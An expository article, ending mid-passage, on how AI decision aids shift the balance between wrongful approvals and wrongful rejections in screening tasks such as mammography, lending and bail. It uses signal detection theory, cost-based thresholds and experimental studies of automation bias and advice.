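# How AI assistance changes the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections

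## Two kinds of wrong decision and the threshold between them

Screening means deciding which cases may go ahead and which should be stopped. Radiologists reading mammograms, loan officers, judges setting bail, content moderators and tennis line judges all do it. Any of them can make a wrongful approval, which passes a case they should have stopped, or a wrongful rejection, which stops a case they should have passed.

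Software now advises or checks people in all of these jobs. Researchers commonly judge it by whether people perform better with it, as Benk and Miller (2026) point out in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. But a tool can also change the error balance, the number of wrongful approvals relative to the number of wrongful rejections, even when the total number of mistakes stays the same. A hospital could miss fewer cancers but recall more healthy women, or the reverse, and report the same accuracy as before.

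| Field | Wrongful approval | Wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | Clearing a patient who has cancer | Recalling a healthy patient for more tests |
| Lending | Granting a loan that defaults | Refusing a borrower who would have repaid |
| Bail | Releasing a defendant who then misses court or commits an offence | Detaining a defendant who would have come back and stayed out of trouble |
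| Content moderation | Leaving up a post that breaks the rules | Removing a permitted post |
| Tennis line calls | Calling a ball "in" that landed out | Calling a ball "out" that landed in |

"Wrongful" here means wrong in light of the facts, including facts that only come out later. It doesn't mean careless. The distinction hardly matters in tennis, where the ball landed on one side of the line or the other and the Hawk-Eye camera system can locate the bounce with a reported average error of 3.6 mm. It matters a lot for bail. As Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, nobody can call a release decision a mistake without first deciding how to weigh the risks of release against the costs of detention. A judge who releases 100 defendants, each with a 10% chance of missing court, should expect about ten to miss it, and may have judged every one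 of them correctly. (Bail and lending share a further problem, selective labels: nobody finds out what the detained defendant or the refused borrower would have done.)

"False positive", the usual name for one of these errors, is ambiguous because "positive" refers to whatever the test is meant to detect, and that differs between fields. Medical tests are meant to detect disease, so a false positive is a healthy patient whose result indicates disease, which is a wrongful rejection. In lending, the term is used for both errors. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), a paper on fairness in prediction, takes "not defaulting on a loan" as the positive outcome, so a false positive is a wrongful approval of a borrower who looked safe and then defaulted. In *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn,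 the positive class is bad credit, so a false positive is a wrongful rejection of a good borrower labelled bad.

"Type I error" is also ambiguous. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* reports that the tennis researchers use it for calling a ball in when it was out, which is a wrongful approval. In medical testing, it normally means finding a disease that the patient doesn't have.

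### Rates, counts and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that a reviewer stops, and specificity is the share of good cases that the reviewer passes. Precision is the share of stopped cases that are bad. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for patients with and without cancer. Sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whom the radiologist recalled, and specificity is the share of patients without cancer whom the radiologist cleared. Precision is the share of recalled patients who had cancer. It depends heavily on the base rate, whereas sensitivity and specificity do not, as long as the bad cases remain as hard to spot as before and the good ones as easy to clear.

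This happened by accident in a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica assembled on defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing mistake had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the predictive values (precision, and the matching figure for people the tool rated low-risk) but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

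### Discrimination and the criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell bad cases from good ones and how much evidence the reviewer requires before rejecting a case. A count of errors reflects both without separating them. Engineers developed the theory for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists then adopted it.

The theory places every case on a single scale of evidence against it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with pressure inside the eye, a sign of glaucoma. In its simplified example, normal eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor has to pick a threshold, or cutpoint, and treat every reading above it as suspect. If the evidence and the doctor's skill stay the same, lowering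 the threshold catches more glaucoma but also alarms more people with healthy eyes.

The standard measures need only two numbers. H, the hit rate, is the share of bad cases that the reviewer stops, which is the same thing as sensitivity. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of good cases that the reviewer stops, or one minus specificity. The function Z turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations: Z(0.5) is 0, and Z(0.05) is about −1.64. Then, in the form that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*:

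d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is the distance between the average good case and the average bad case, and at zero the reviewer can't tell the two groups apart. The second, c, is the criterion, which measures where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the groups. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence to stop a case, and so errs towards wrongful approval. A negative c means the reviewer stops cases readily.

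Two terms here cause confusion. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which is different from the sensitivity defined above. Swets and his co-authors call a threshold "lenient" when little evidence is enough to trigger a positive decision, but such a threshold is harsh for the person under scrutiny, so it is clearer to call thresholds "high" or "low".

Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who follows up a mammogram when the chance of cancer reaches 5%, catching 80% of cancers and flagging 20% of healthy women. If the radiologist acts at 2% instead, the figures become 95% and 50%. The formulas give nearly the same d′ for both thresholds (1.68 and 1.64), but the criterion falls from 0 to −0.82. The radiologist is no better at detecting cancer but acts on weaker evidence, finding 15 more of every 100 cancers and flagging 30 more of every 100 women without cancer.

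People have long confused differences in threshold with differences in discernment, although the remedy for one won't fix the other. In 1949 the radiologist Garland told colleagues that different readers sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which baffled the profession until it emerged that different thresholds were partly to blame. Stanislaw and Todorov also mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because their threshold changes, not because they become less able to spot faults.

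The separation works fully only if the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Otherwise, d′ will change when the threshold moves, even if the reviewer is just as discerning as before. Researchers can't test this assumption with pass-or-stop decisions alone; they need graded confidence ratings. In small experiments, a participant may also catch every bad case, which gives a hit rate of 1. Z of 1 is infinite, so the analyst has to adjust the figures before computing d′. A small change in d′ from a short yes-or-no experiment is therefore somewhat suspect.

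### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2 sees 1,000 cases, half of them bad. Rearranging the two formulas gives Z(H) = d′/2 − c and Z(F) = −d′/2 − c. If c is +0.5, Z(H) is 0.5 and Z(F) is −1.5, which correspond to a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. The reviewer misses 31% of the 500 bad cases, or about 154, and wrongly stops 6.7% of the 500 good ones, or about 33.

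If c moves to −0.5 and nothing else changes, the hit rate rises to 93%, the false-alarm rate rises to 31%, and the two error counts swap. Accuracy stays at about 81%.

| Base rate | c | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.5 | 154 | 33 | 81% | 91% |
| 50% | −0.5 | 33 | 154 | 81% | 75% |
| 5% | +0.5 | 15 | 63 | 92% | 35% |
| 5% | −0.5 | 3 | 293 | 70% | 14% |

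An organisation that tracked only accuracy would see no change between the first row and the second. Something similar has happened with real people and AI advice. In an online experiment with 290 participants, Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy between groups, but the groups that received recommendations had lower thresholds than the group that worked alone.

The bottom half of the table has the same reviewer, with the same d′ and the same two criteria, but only 50 of the 1,000 cases are bad. Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. With c at +0.5, the reviewer still misses 31% of bad cases and stops under 7% of good ones, so by rates the reviewer leans towards approval. Yet the reviewer makes four wrongful rejections for every wrongful approval, because there are so many more good cases that a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the bad ones.

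Comparing error counts from before and after a tool arrives can therefore be misleading. If the mix of incoming cases changed over the same period, the balance of errors will have changed even if every reviewer behaved exactly as before. From the first row to the third, the balance falls from 4.6 wrongful approvals per wrongful rejection to about 0.25, although the reviewer has not changed.

Accuracy is also a poor guide when bad cases are rare. Someone who approved all 1,000 cases would be right 95% of the time, more often than either reviewer in the bottom half of the table. This reviewer's most accurate threshold is a c of about 1.47, which reaches 96% accuracy while missing 34 of the 50 bad cases. Machine-learning systems have the same problem. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, warn that if the rare class makes up about 1% of the data,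 most standard classifiers will probably label everything as the common class. They add that this would often be the right thing to do if all errors were equally serious.

### The best threshold depends on what errors cost

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm, and once each has been assigned a cost, a few lines of algebra give the best threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general argument. Here, C(wrongful approval) and C(wrongful rejection) are the two costs, and p is the probability that a case is bad.

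Passing the case does damage only if it is bad, so the expected cost of passing it is p × C(wrongful approval). Stopping it does damage only if it is good, so the expected cost of stopping it is (1 − p) × C(wrongful rejection). Stopping is the cheaper choice when the second quantity is smaller than the first. Gathering the terms in p gives the rule: stop the case when

p > C(wrongful rejection) / [C(wrongful approval) + C(wrongful rejection)]

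If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for rejecting a case is a 50% probability that it is bad. If a wrongful approval is five times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the threshold is 1/(5 + 1), or about 17%. So it can make sense to stop a case that is probably fine. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The scikit-learn tutorial uses the same five-to-one ratio but gives the threshold as 1/5. That figure is the odds at the threshold, and the matching probability is 1/6.

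The costs in this rule are differences. The cost of refusing a good borrower is what the bank loses compared with lending to them. Elkan shows how easy it is to misstate these costs, using a German credit dataset whose published costs are 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for either correct decision. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer was, so the two kinds of refusal can't have different costs when measured from the same starting point. The error leaves the threshold at 1/6 but makes the totals wrong. A bank that gains 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 5 on each default ends up 4 units down with one customer of each of the four types, and 4 units ahead with four borrowers who repay. The gap is 8 units, but the published costs give a gap of 6.

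The base rate seems to have vanished from the rule, but it is inside p: the same suspicious shadow on a scan means a lower probability of cancer in a population where cancer is rare. Swets and colleagues give a version that brings it back into view. It concerns the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is to come from a bad case than from a good one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer should stop a case when that number exceeds

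[share of good cases / share of bad cases] × [C(wrongful rejection) / C(wrongful approval)]

When a third of cases are bad and the costs are equal, the evidence has to be twice as likely to come from a bad case as from a good one to justify a rejection. When 5% are bad, it has to be 19 times as likely. Ling and Sheng note that base rates and costs are interchangeable here, so doubling the share of bad cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. A doctor who moves from a specialist clinic to mass screening, where fewer patients are ill, should therefore raise their threshold. For this reason, a change in c is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

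The rule also works in reverse. The probability at which someone chooses to act implies how bad they consider one error relative to the other, whether or not they meant to compare them. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If his threshold were 50%, he would be treating them as equally bad, which Vickers and colleagues think few men would do. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to state the ratio behind their choices, or are unaware that there is one.

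### Improvement, harm or a change of policy

A tool that improves discrimination makes it possible to reduce both errors, but how much each one falls depends on the threshold. In an early case reported by Swets and colleagues, six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, they went from catching 67% of cancers to catching 80%. With a different threshold, they could have kept catching 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. In a referral hospital with 1,000 patients, 32% of whom have cancer, the choice between these thresholds is a choice between finding 42 more cancers and sparing 82 healthy patients a false alarm.

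A tool can also move the threshold without changing discrimination, for instance because reviewers get used to deferring to its warnings. Suppose a tool moves c from +0.5 to −0.5 for the reviewer in the bottom half of the table above, when 5% of cases are bad. Wrongful approvals fall by 12 and wrongful rejections rise by 230, or about 19 more wrongful rejections for each wrongful approval avoided. That trade is well worth making for a screening programme that considers a missed cancer fifty times as bad as a needless recall, but it's a serious loss for a lender that puts a default at five times the cost of a lost customer. Almog and colleagues found a similar tipping point in tennis, where line judges changed their calls once players could challenge them. If both errors are equally bad and correcting them has no drawback, that change makes the review system more valuable than it would be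 with the old calls. It makes the system less valuable once an uncorrected "in" error is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected "out" error.

Often, though, nobody has stated a ratio. Running the cost rule backwards gives the ratio that a threshold implies. At the old threshold, this same reviewer was acting as if a wrongful approval were about 7 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, and at the new one, about 52 times as bad. This large change of policy can happen without anyone in the organisation deciding on it. If the organisation tracks only sensitivity, the change will look like progress, because the share of bad cases caught rises from 69% to 93%.

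## Ways an AI aid can move a reviewer's threshold

An AI aid can shift the balance of errors by changing how the workflow combines opinions, even if every reviewer judges exactly as before. It can also lead reviewers to want more or less evidence, search less carefully, or worry about different mistakes. These causes can produce the same error counts, but each can be tested against evidence.

### Who has to agree before a case stops

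Suppose a person and a tool each catch 80% of bad cases and pass 90% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. The organisation has to decide what happens when they disagree.

If it stops a case when either of them flags it, a bad case gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Sensitivity rises to 96%. But a good case now has to get past both of them, so specificity falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the organisation stops a case only when both flag it, sensitivity falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and specificity rises to 99%. In 1,000 cases of which 50 are bad, that gives:

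| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 90% | 10 | 95 | 0.22 |
| Stop if either flags | 96% | 81% | 2 | 181 | −0.44 |
| Stop only if both flag | 64% | 99% | 18 | 10 | 0.98 |

Discrimination improves under both rules, from a d′ of 2.1 to about 2.7, because two independent assessments contain more information than one. The criterion moves in opposite directions under the two rules, although the person's and the tool's individual thresholds stay the same. A manager who saw wrongful rejections nearly double under the "either" rule might wrongly conclude that staff had become more cautious.

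Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the person and the tool look at the same scan and may miss the same faint signs. Meyer and Kuchar point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) that this overlap is common and reduces the benefit of combining them. If the tool catches only half of what the person misses, the "either" rule gives a sensitivity of 90% instead of 96%, but the shift is still in the same direction.

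In triage, the tool approves the lowest-risk cases on its own and people review the rest. A case is rejected only if the tool refers it to a person and that person rejects it, so triage is the "both" rule with the tool's threshold set very low. As long as people judge the remaining cases as they did before, triage can only add wrongful approvals and remove wrongful rejections.

The number of wrongful approvals AI adds depends on where the cut-off falls. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculated this for 99,489 past examinations from Norway's breast screening programme. If AI had cleared every examination with a risk score from 1 to 5, radiologists would have had 55.4% fewer to read, and the AI would have cleared 15 of the 688 cancers that screening found (2.2%). Raising the cut-off to 7 would have saved another 15,297 readings and cleared six more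 cancers, or about one for every 2,500 readings saved. These figures leave out any cancers the radiologists had missed.

Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, was more hopeful. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, he suggested that an AI could flag every cancer and still label half of normal mammograms as normal. But the test set he was discussing had only 75 cancers. A tool that missed 2.2% of cancers, as in the Norwegian calculation, would have roughly a one-in-five chance of catching all 75.

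The tool can also recall the most suspicious cases on its own. This is an "either" rule, and it adds wrongful rejections. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes a simulation in which AI cleared the normal-looking mammograms, recalled the suspicious ones, and left radiologists to read the rest. False positives fell by 25.1% and the workload by 62.6%, with sensitivity no worse than before. So the AI must have spared more healthy women from recall than it wrongly recalled.

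### Separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged cases

Most aids leave the decision to a person, who sees both the case and the tool's output. This person ought to have two thresholds, a lower one for cases the tool flags and a higher one for cases it doesn't. Robinson and Sorkin described this in 1985 as the "contingent criterion" model.

The size of each adjustment depends only on how good the tool is. According to the formulas that Meyer and Kuchar set out, an alarm multiplies the strength of evidence needed to stop a case by

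[share of good cases the tool flags] / [share of bad cases the tool flags]

and silence multiplies it by

[share of good cases the tool leaves unflagged] / [share of bad cases the tool leaves unflagged]

For any tool that does better than chance, the first fraction is below 1 and the second is above 1.

In their example, the person and the tool are equally good (d′ = 1), half of all cases are bad, and a wrongful approval costs twice as much as a wrongful rejection. The tool flags 79% of bad cases and 42% of good ones. Working alone, the person should set c at −0.69. With the tool, c should drop to −1.32 after an alarm and rise to +0.31 after silence. From these thresholds one can calculate what happens if the person makes both adjustments, or only one of them:

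| How the person uses the tool | Bad cases stopped | Good cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Works without it | 88% | 58% |
| Adjusts correctly to both alarms and silence | 88% | 45% |
| Adjusts to alarms, ignores silence | 95% | 67% |
| Adjusts to silence, ignores alarms | 82% | 36% |

In this example, using the tool correctly reduces wrongful rejections but doesn't increase detections. Even this ideal use moves the overall criterion from −0.69 to −0.54. The bottom two rows show how partial use can shift the balance toward either wrongful approvals or wrongful rejections.

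In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer proposed calling the two adjustments compliance, which means acting on an alarm, and reliance, which means holding back when there isn't one. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler measured both in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) as changes in the criterion, c, from its unaided value. Compliance is how far c falls after an alarm, and reliance is how far it rises when there is no alarm. In the example above, ideal compliance is 0.63 and ideal reliance is 1.01.

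In theory, compliance and reliance should be independent. Compliance should depend on the precision of the tool's alarms, and reliance on the share of unflagged cases that are good. If a tool often raises false alarms, reviewers should therefore trust its alarms less and pass some cases it rightly flagged (the "cry wolf" effect). If it often misses bad cases, they should trust it less when it raises no alarm, keep checking unflagged cases, and stop some good ones.

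Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

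The miss-prone alarm had the predicted effect. People responded to it as fast as they did to the perfect alarm (in about 0.4 seconds) but kept checking the gauge when it was silent. People with the false-alarm-prone version took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, presumably because they were double-checking. They also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge then too, even though this alarm never missed a failure. False alarms had reduced people's reliance on the alarm's silence as well as their compliance with its warnings.

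Participants' rates of agreement with the alarm also imply that, with the perfect alarm, each person made an average of about 2 wrongful approvals (unreported failures) and 3 wrongful rejections. The figures were about 2 and 7 with the miss-prone alarm, and about 3 and 12 with the false-alarm-prone one. Both faulty alarms therefore mainly added wrongful rejections. But each group had only seven or eight people, and the differences in their overall thresholds were not statistically significant.

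One explanation for the asymmetry is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never find out about a miss. Wiczorek and colleagues still found the asymmetry in an experiment designed to remove this difference. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green light, and learned after each trial whether they had been right. Changing how often the green light was right had no significant effect on compliance. But when the red light was right only 75% of the time, participants stopped relying on the green light, even though it was right 90% of the time. Perhaps people fear misses more than false alarms, so they check for themselves whenever they doubt the tool. An imprecise tool would then push its users towards the third row of the table, with more wrongful rejections.

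False alarms may not always do more damage than misses. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, notes that most of the studies that found this difference used difficult detection tasks. An earlier study found that the two kinds of error hurt trust about equally when both were easy to see.

People also tend to adjust too little. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. Wiczorek's students would have done better if they had just followed the lights. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found the same under-reaction in an online fact-checking experiment and traced it mostly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, and much less to distrust of the AI.

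### Looking less carefully

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a tool when it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a false alarm, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because there was no alarm. With a screening tool that flags bad cases, errors of commission lead to wrongful rejections and errors of omission lead to wrongful approvals.

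Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues found that computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, could lead even radiologists who distrusted it to miss cancers. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), they argue that complacency is too simple an explanation for such omissions, though it is a common one, and describe two different ways the software can cause them. A radiologist may stop searching early because nothing is marked, which reduces discrimination. Or the radiologist may search as thoroughly as ever but dismiss a faint abnormality because the software didn't mark it, which raises the threshold.

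Raising the threshold for unmarked areas can be sensible, because a screening programme can recall only a limited number of women. If the software's marks lead to extra recalls, readers have to recall fewer women whose scans have no marks. They may find more cancers overall but still miss some that they would have caught without the software.

This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Making readers record a provisional verdict before they see the marks should keep them searching. But Alberdi and colleagues point out that it may not help if the problem is a raised threshold, and that the extra step could make matters worse by adding time pressure.

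Eye tracking gives some idea of which is happening. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) and looked longer at the lesions. Their overall accuracy improved, so searching less did no net harm here, perhaps because the AI was very accurate.

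A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 mammograms unaided and then again six weeks later with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That small change seems unlikely to explain the drop in sensitivity, so a raised threshold is probably the main cause. Eye tracking can't confirm this, because a reader can look straight at a lesion without registering it.

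Among the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This is more surprising, because readers who simply followed the alarms would have recalled more of these women. One normal mammogram had three AI marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI's help. Perhaps they took the low scores as reassurance. Both changes were towards approval, and the order of the readings may have contributed, since the unaided reading always came first.

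How hard people look also depends on how often they expect to find something. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

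By the usual formulas, c fell from 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the laboratory, while d′ rose from 1.4 to 1.8, so the readers seem to have both lowered their threshold and searched better. The settings differed in more than the base rate, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which added fake targets to a simulated screening task, found a similar shift. Participants detected more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled and discrimination did not improve.

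Triage changes the base rate too, because people see only the cases the tool didn't clear. With the 1-to-5 cut-off in the Norwegian calculation, the share of examinations with a screen-detected cancer would rise from 0.7% overall to 1.5% among those left for radiologists. If readers respond as they did in the laboratory, they'll recall more readily, which would offset some of the wrongful approvals that triage adds.

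Readers may not respond to such a small rise in the base rate. Wolfe, quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, calculates that clearing half of North American screening cases would only raise the rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. The cases that Evans and colleagues planted raised the hospital's rate from about 0.3% to 1%, which they considered too small a change to affect anyone's behaviour. Wolfe suggests that it might matter more whether readers believe cancer is much more common in the remaining cases than it really is.

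### Changed blame

A tool can also move the threshold by changing the consequences a reviewer faces for a mistake. If a judge releases a defendant against a tool's advice and the defendant then commits a crime, the judge may face harsher criticism than if the tool had given no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this effect in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, errors made against the recommendation carry an extra personal penalty, perhaps because they trigger an audit, or because people feel a loss more keenly when they could have avoided it by following the advice.

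Blame for going against a tool's recommendation adds to the cost of an error in the cost rule, which pushes decisions towards whatever the tool recommends. With costs of 5 for a wrongful approval and 1 for a wrongful rejection, a judge without a tool should detain anyone whose risk exceeds 1/(5 + 1), or 17%. If the tool recommends detention and going against it adds 5 to the cost of a wrongful approval, the threshold falls to 1/(5 + 5 + 1), or 9%. If the tool recommends release and going against it adds 1 to the cost of a wrongful rejection, the threshold rises to (1 + 1)/(5 + 1 + 1), or 29%.

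McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the effect with a simple example. The person and the tool each see a different number between 0 and 1, and a case is bad if the two add up to at least 1. The tool recommends stopping the case when its own number is above one half. With the costs above, the errors per 1,000 cases come to:

| Situation | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 14 | 347 |
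| Advice, no extra blame | 7 | 174 |
| Advice, extra cost of 5 for passing a bad case against it | 4.5 | 190 |

The information in the advice halves both kinds of error. The blame then adds about seven wrongful rejections for every wrongful approval it prevents, which does more harm than good when a wrongful approval is only five times as bad. Advice is still better than no advice here, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation would do more harm than good. They suggest that the tool should give the more distorting recommendation less often and make no recommendation in borderline cases.

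Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail in Kentucky, argues instead that judges who follow a recommendation are blamed less for a visible mistake, because the tool's designers share the blame. If a recommendation to release halves the weight a judge gives to a wrongful approval, from 5 to 2.5, the threshold rises to 1/(2.5 + 1), again 29%. Nobody could tell from a judge's decisions whether the judge feared blame for refusing release or felt protected when granting it. Researchers can, however, separate the effect of blame from that of information by adding a recommendation to a risk prediction that judges already had.

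When a tool reviews decisions afterwards, as Hawk-Eye does in tennis challenges, the official can't use its answer when making the call. The review can still move the official's threshold, because an error now carries the embarrassment of being publicly overruled. Suppose that embarrassment adds 5 to the penalty for each error. The threshold in the bail example would go from 17% to (1 + 5)/(5 + 5 + 1 + 5), or 38%. Equal embarrassment for both errors pulls the threshold towards 50%, whatever relative penalties the organisation had in mind. If only one kind of error is open to challenge, people will lean towards the other. For example, a moderation system that lets users appeal against removals, but has no check on posts left up, gives moderators a reason to leave more up.

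### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | Pushes towards | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a case if either reviewer flags it | Rejection | Applying the rule to the reviewers' separate unaided decisions doesn't reproduce the shift |
| Stopping only if both flag it, or triage that only clears cases | Approval | As above |
| Compliance with alarms | Rejection | The threshold for flagged cases is no lower than in unaided work |
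| Reliance on silence | Approval | The threshold for unflagged cases is no higher than in unaided work |
| Less searching when the tool is silent | Approval | Discrimination on unflagged cases is as good as in unaided work |
| A higher base rate after triage | Rejection | Reviewers treat the same case alike whatever the mix of cases around it |
| Blame for going against advice | Whatever the tool recommends | Adding a recommendation to a known prediction changes nothing |
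| Public correction afterwards | Either, depending on which error costs the reviewer more | The threshold stays put when public review begins |

Several of these effects can operate at once and cancel out. If reviewers lower their threshold for flagged cases and raise it for unflagged ones, the overall threshold may hardly change, even though the decision on a borderline case now depends much more on whether the tool flags it. A study can detect this only if it analyses flagged and unflagged cases separately.

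## Controlled experiments in which the right answer was known

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case and can decide when the tool will be wrong. They can therefore count both kinds of error and test separately how the tool's false alarms and missed cases affect people. But the conditions are artificial: sessions are short, bad cases are far more common than in real life, and mistakes hurt nobody.

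### Recommendations and a cautious starting point

The online experiment by Benk and Miller is the most direct test of whether advice moves the criterion. Participants saw 16 words, including misleading clues, and judged whether a particular theme was present. The task stood in for a forensic analyst's decision about whether evidence matches a suspect. Saying the theme is present corresponds to stopping a case, so missing a real theme is a wrongful approval and reporting an absent one is a wrongful rejection.

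Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group worked alone. Three groups received recommendations from a simulated AI, built from GPT-4's answers and set to be right 70% of the time. The first saw only the recommendation, the second also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, and the third could explore other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

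The five groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or d′, but their thresholds (c) differed. People working alone had a c of 1.16, which means they wanted a lot of evidence before saying a theme was present. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19 on their own, by 0.21 with the option to explore, and by 0.34 with an explanation. In the group that explored without a recommendation, c was only 0.09 lower, which could easily be chance. These participants were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, against 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

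Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but a lower threshold is harmful only if the old one was better. They don't weigh the two errors against each other or say how many puzzles contained the theme, so judging the shift requires assumptions. A person with a d′ of 1 and a c of 1.16 finds 25% of real themes and accepts 5% of false ones. At a c of 0.82, the level to which the explained recommendations lowered it, the same person finds 37% and accepts 9%. If half the puzzles contain the theme and both errors are equally bad, the best c is 0, so the recommendations moved people in the right direction and should have raised accuracy from about 60% to 64%. That gain is less than half a puzzle per person in a ten-puzzle test, so it's no surprise that the experiment didn't detect it.

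In the forensic case, by contrast, the shift does more harm than good if a false accusation is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a missed match, assuming the same d′ and an even mix of cases. Most people would surely put the ratio higher. If it were ten, the best c would be about 2.3, and even the people working alone would have been too quick to find a match.

Sensible use of the advice might also produce a shift in this direction. Someone who already answers "absent" to most puzzles has little room to do so more often when the AI agrees, so the advice mainly affects their answers when the AI says "present". The contingent criterion model predicts a lower threshold for answering "present" on those puzzles and a higher one on the rest, but the published figures combine the two.

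The effect may grow with exposure. People who saw recommendations, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds between the practice puzzles and the test, whereas those who worked alone did not. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but did not differ in c. This is weak evidence, because their participants were members of the public and similar average thresholds don't show that advice moves knowledgeable people as much as others.

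### When the tool declines to answer

One way to protect people from a tool's mistakes is to hide its output when it is likely to be wrong, which engineers call selective prediction. They usually estimate the benefits by simulation, using people's unaided decisions for the cases where the output is hidden. This assumes that people who know the output has been hidden will act like people who have no tool.

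*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), some combination of them, or none. The clinicians decided whether to give each patient the standard treatment for each condition, which was antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Here, failing to treat a condition the patient has counts as a wrongful approval, and treating one the patient doesn't have counts as a wrongful rejection.

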